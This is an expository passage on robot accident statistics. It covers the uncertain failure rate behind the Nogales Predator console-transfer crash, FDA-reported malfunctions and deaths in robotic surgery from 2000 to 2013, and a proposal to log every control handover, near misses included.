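An accident report describes one failure in detail but usually leaves out how often the same procedure worked. The Nogales control station's log listed 16 console freezes in about four and a half months, but the NTSB does not say how many of these led to a transfer between consoles in flight. One failure would be about 6% of the transfers if all 16 did, and half if only two did. The case for fixing the lever is strong either way, but the lower rate would suggest that the pilots usually followed the checklist much more reliably.

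Surgical robots have better accident data because the number of operations was counted too, which makes it possible to calculate a rate and see whether it changes. *Robot Accident Investigation* cites a survey of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons performed more than 1.75 million robotic procedures. The reports included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths, or about one reported malfunction for every 220 procedures and one reported death for every 12,000. Hospitals may not have reported every malfunction, and some of the deaths may have had other causes.

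Operators could collect the same information about handovers of control automatically. The robot would log every transfer, including the successful ones, with the position of the controls before and after and the picture the operator had at the time. The log would also catch near misses. If a Predator pilot reached for the transfer switch with the lever in the middle and corrected it at the last moment, there would be no crash for investigators to report on, but the log would record a mistake that the next pilot might not notice in time.
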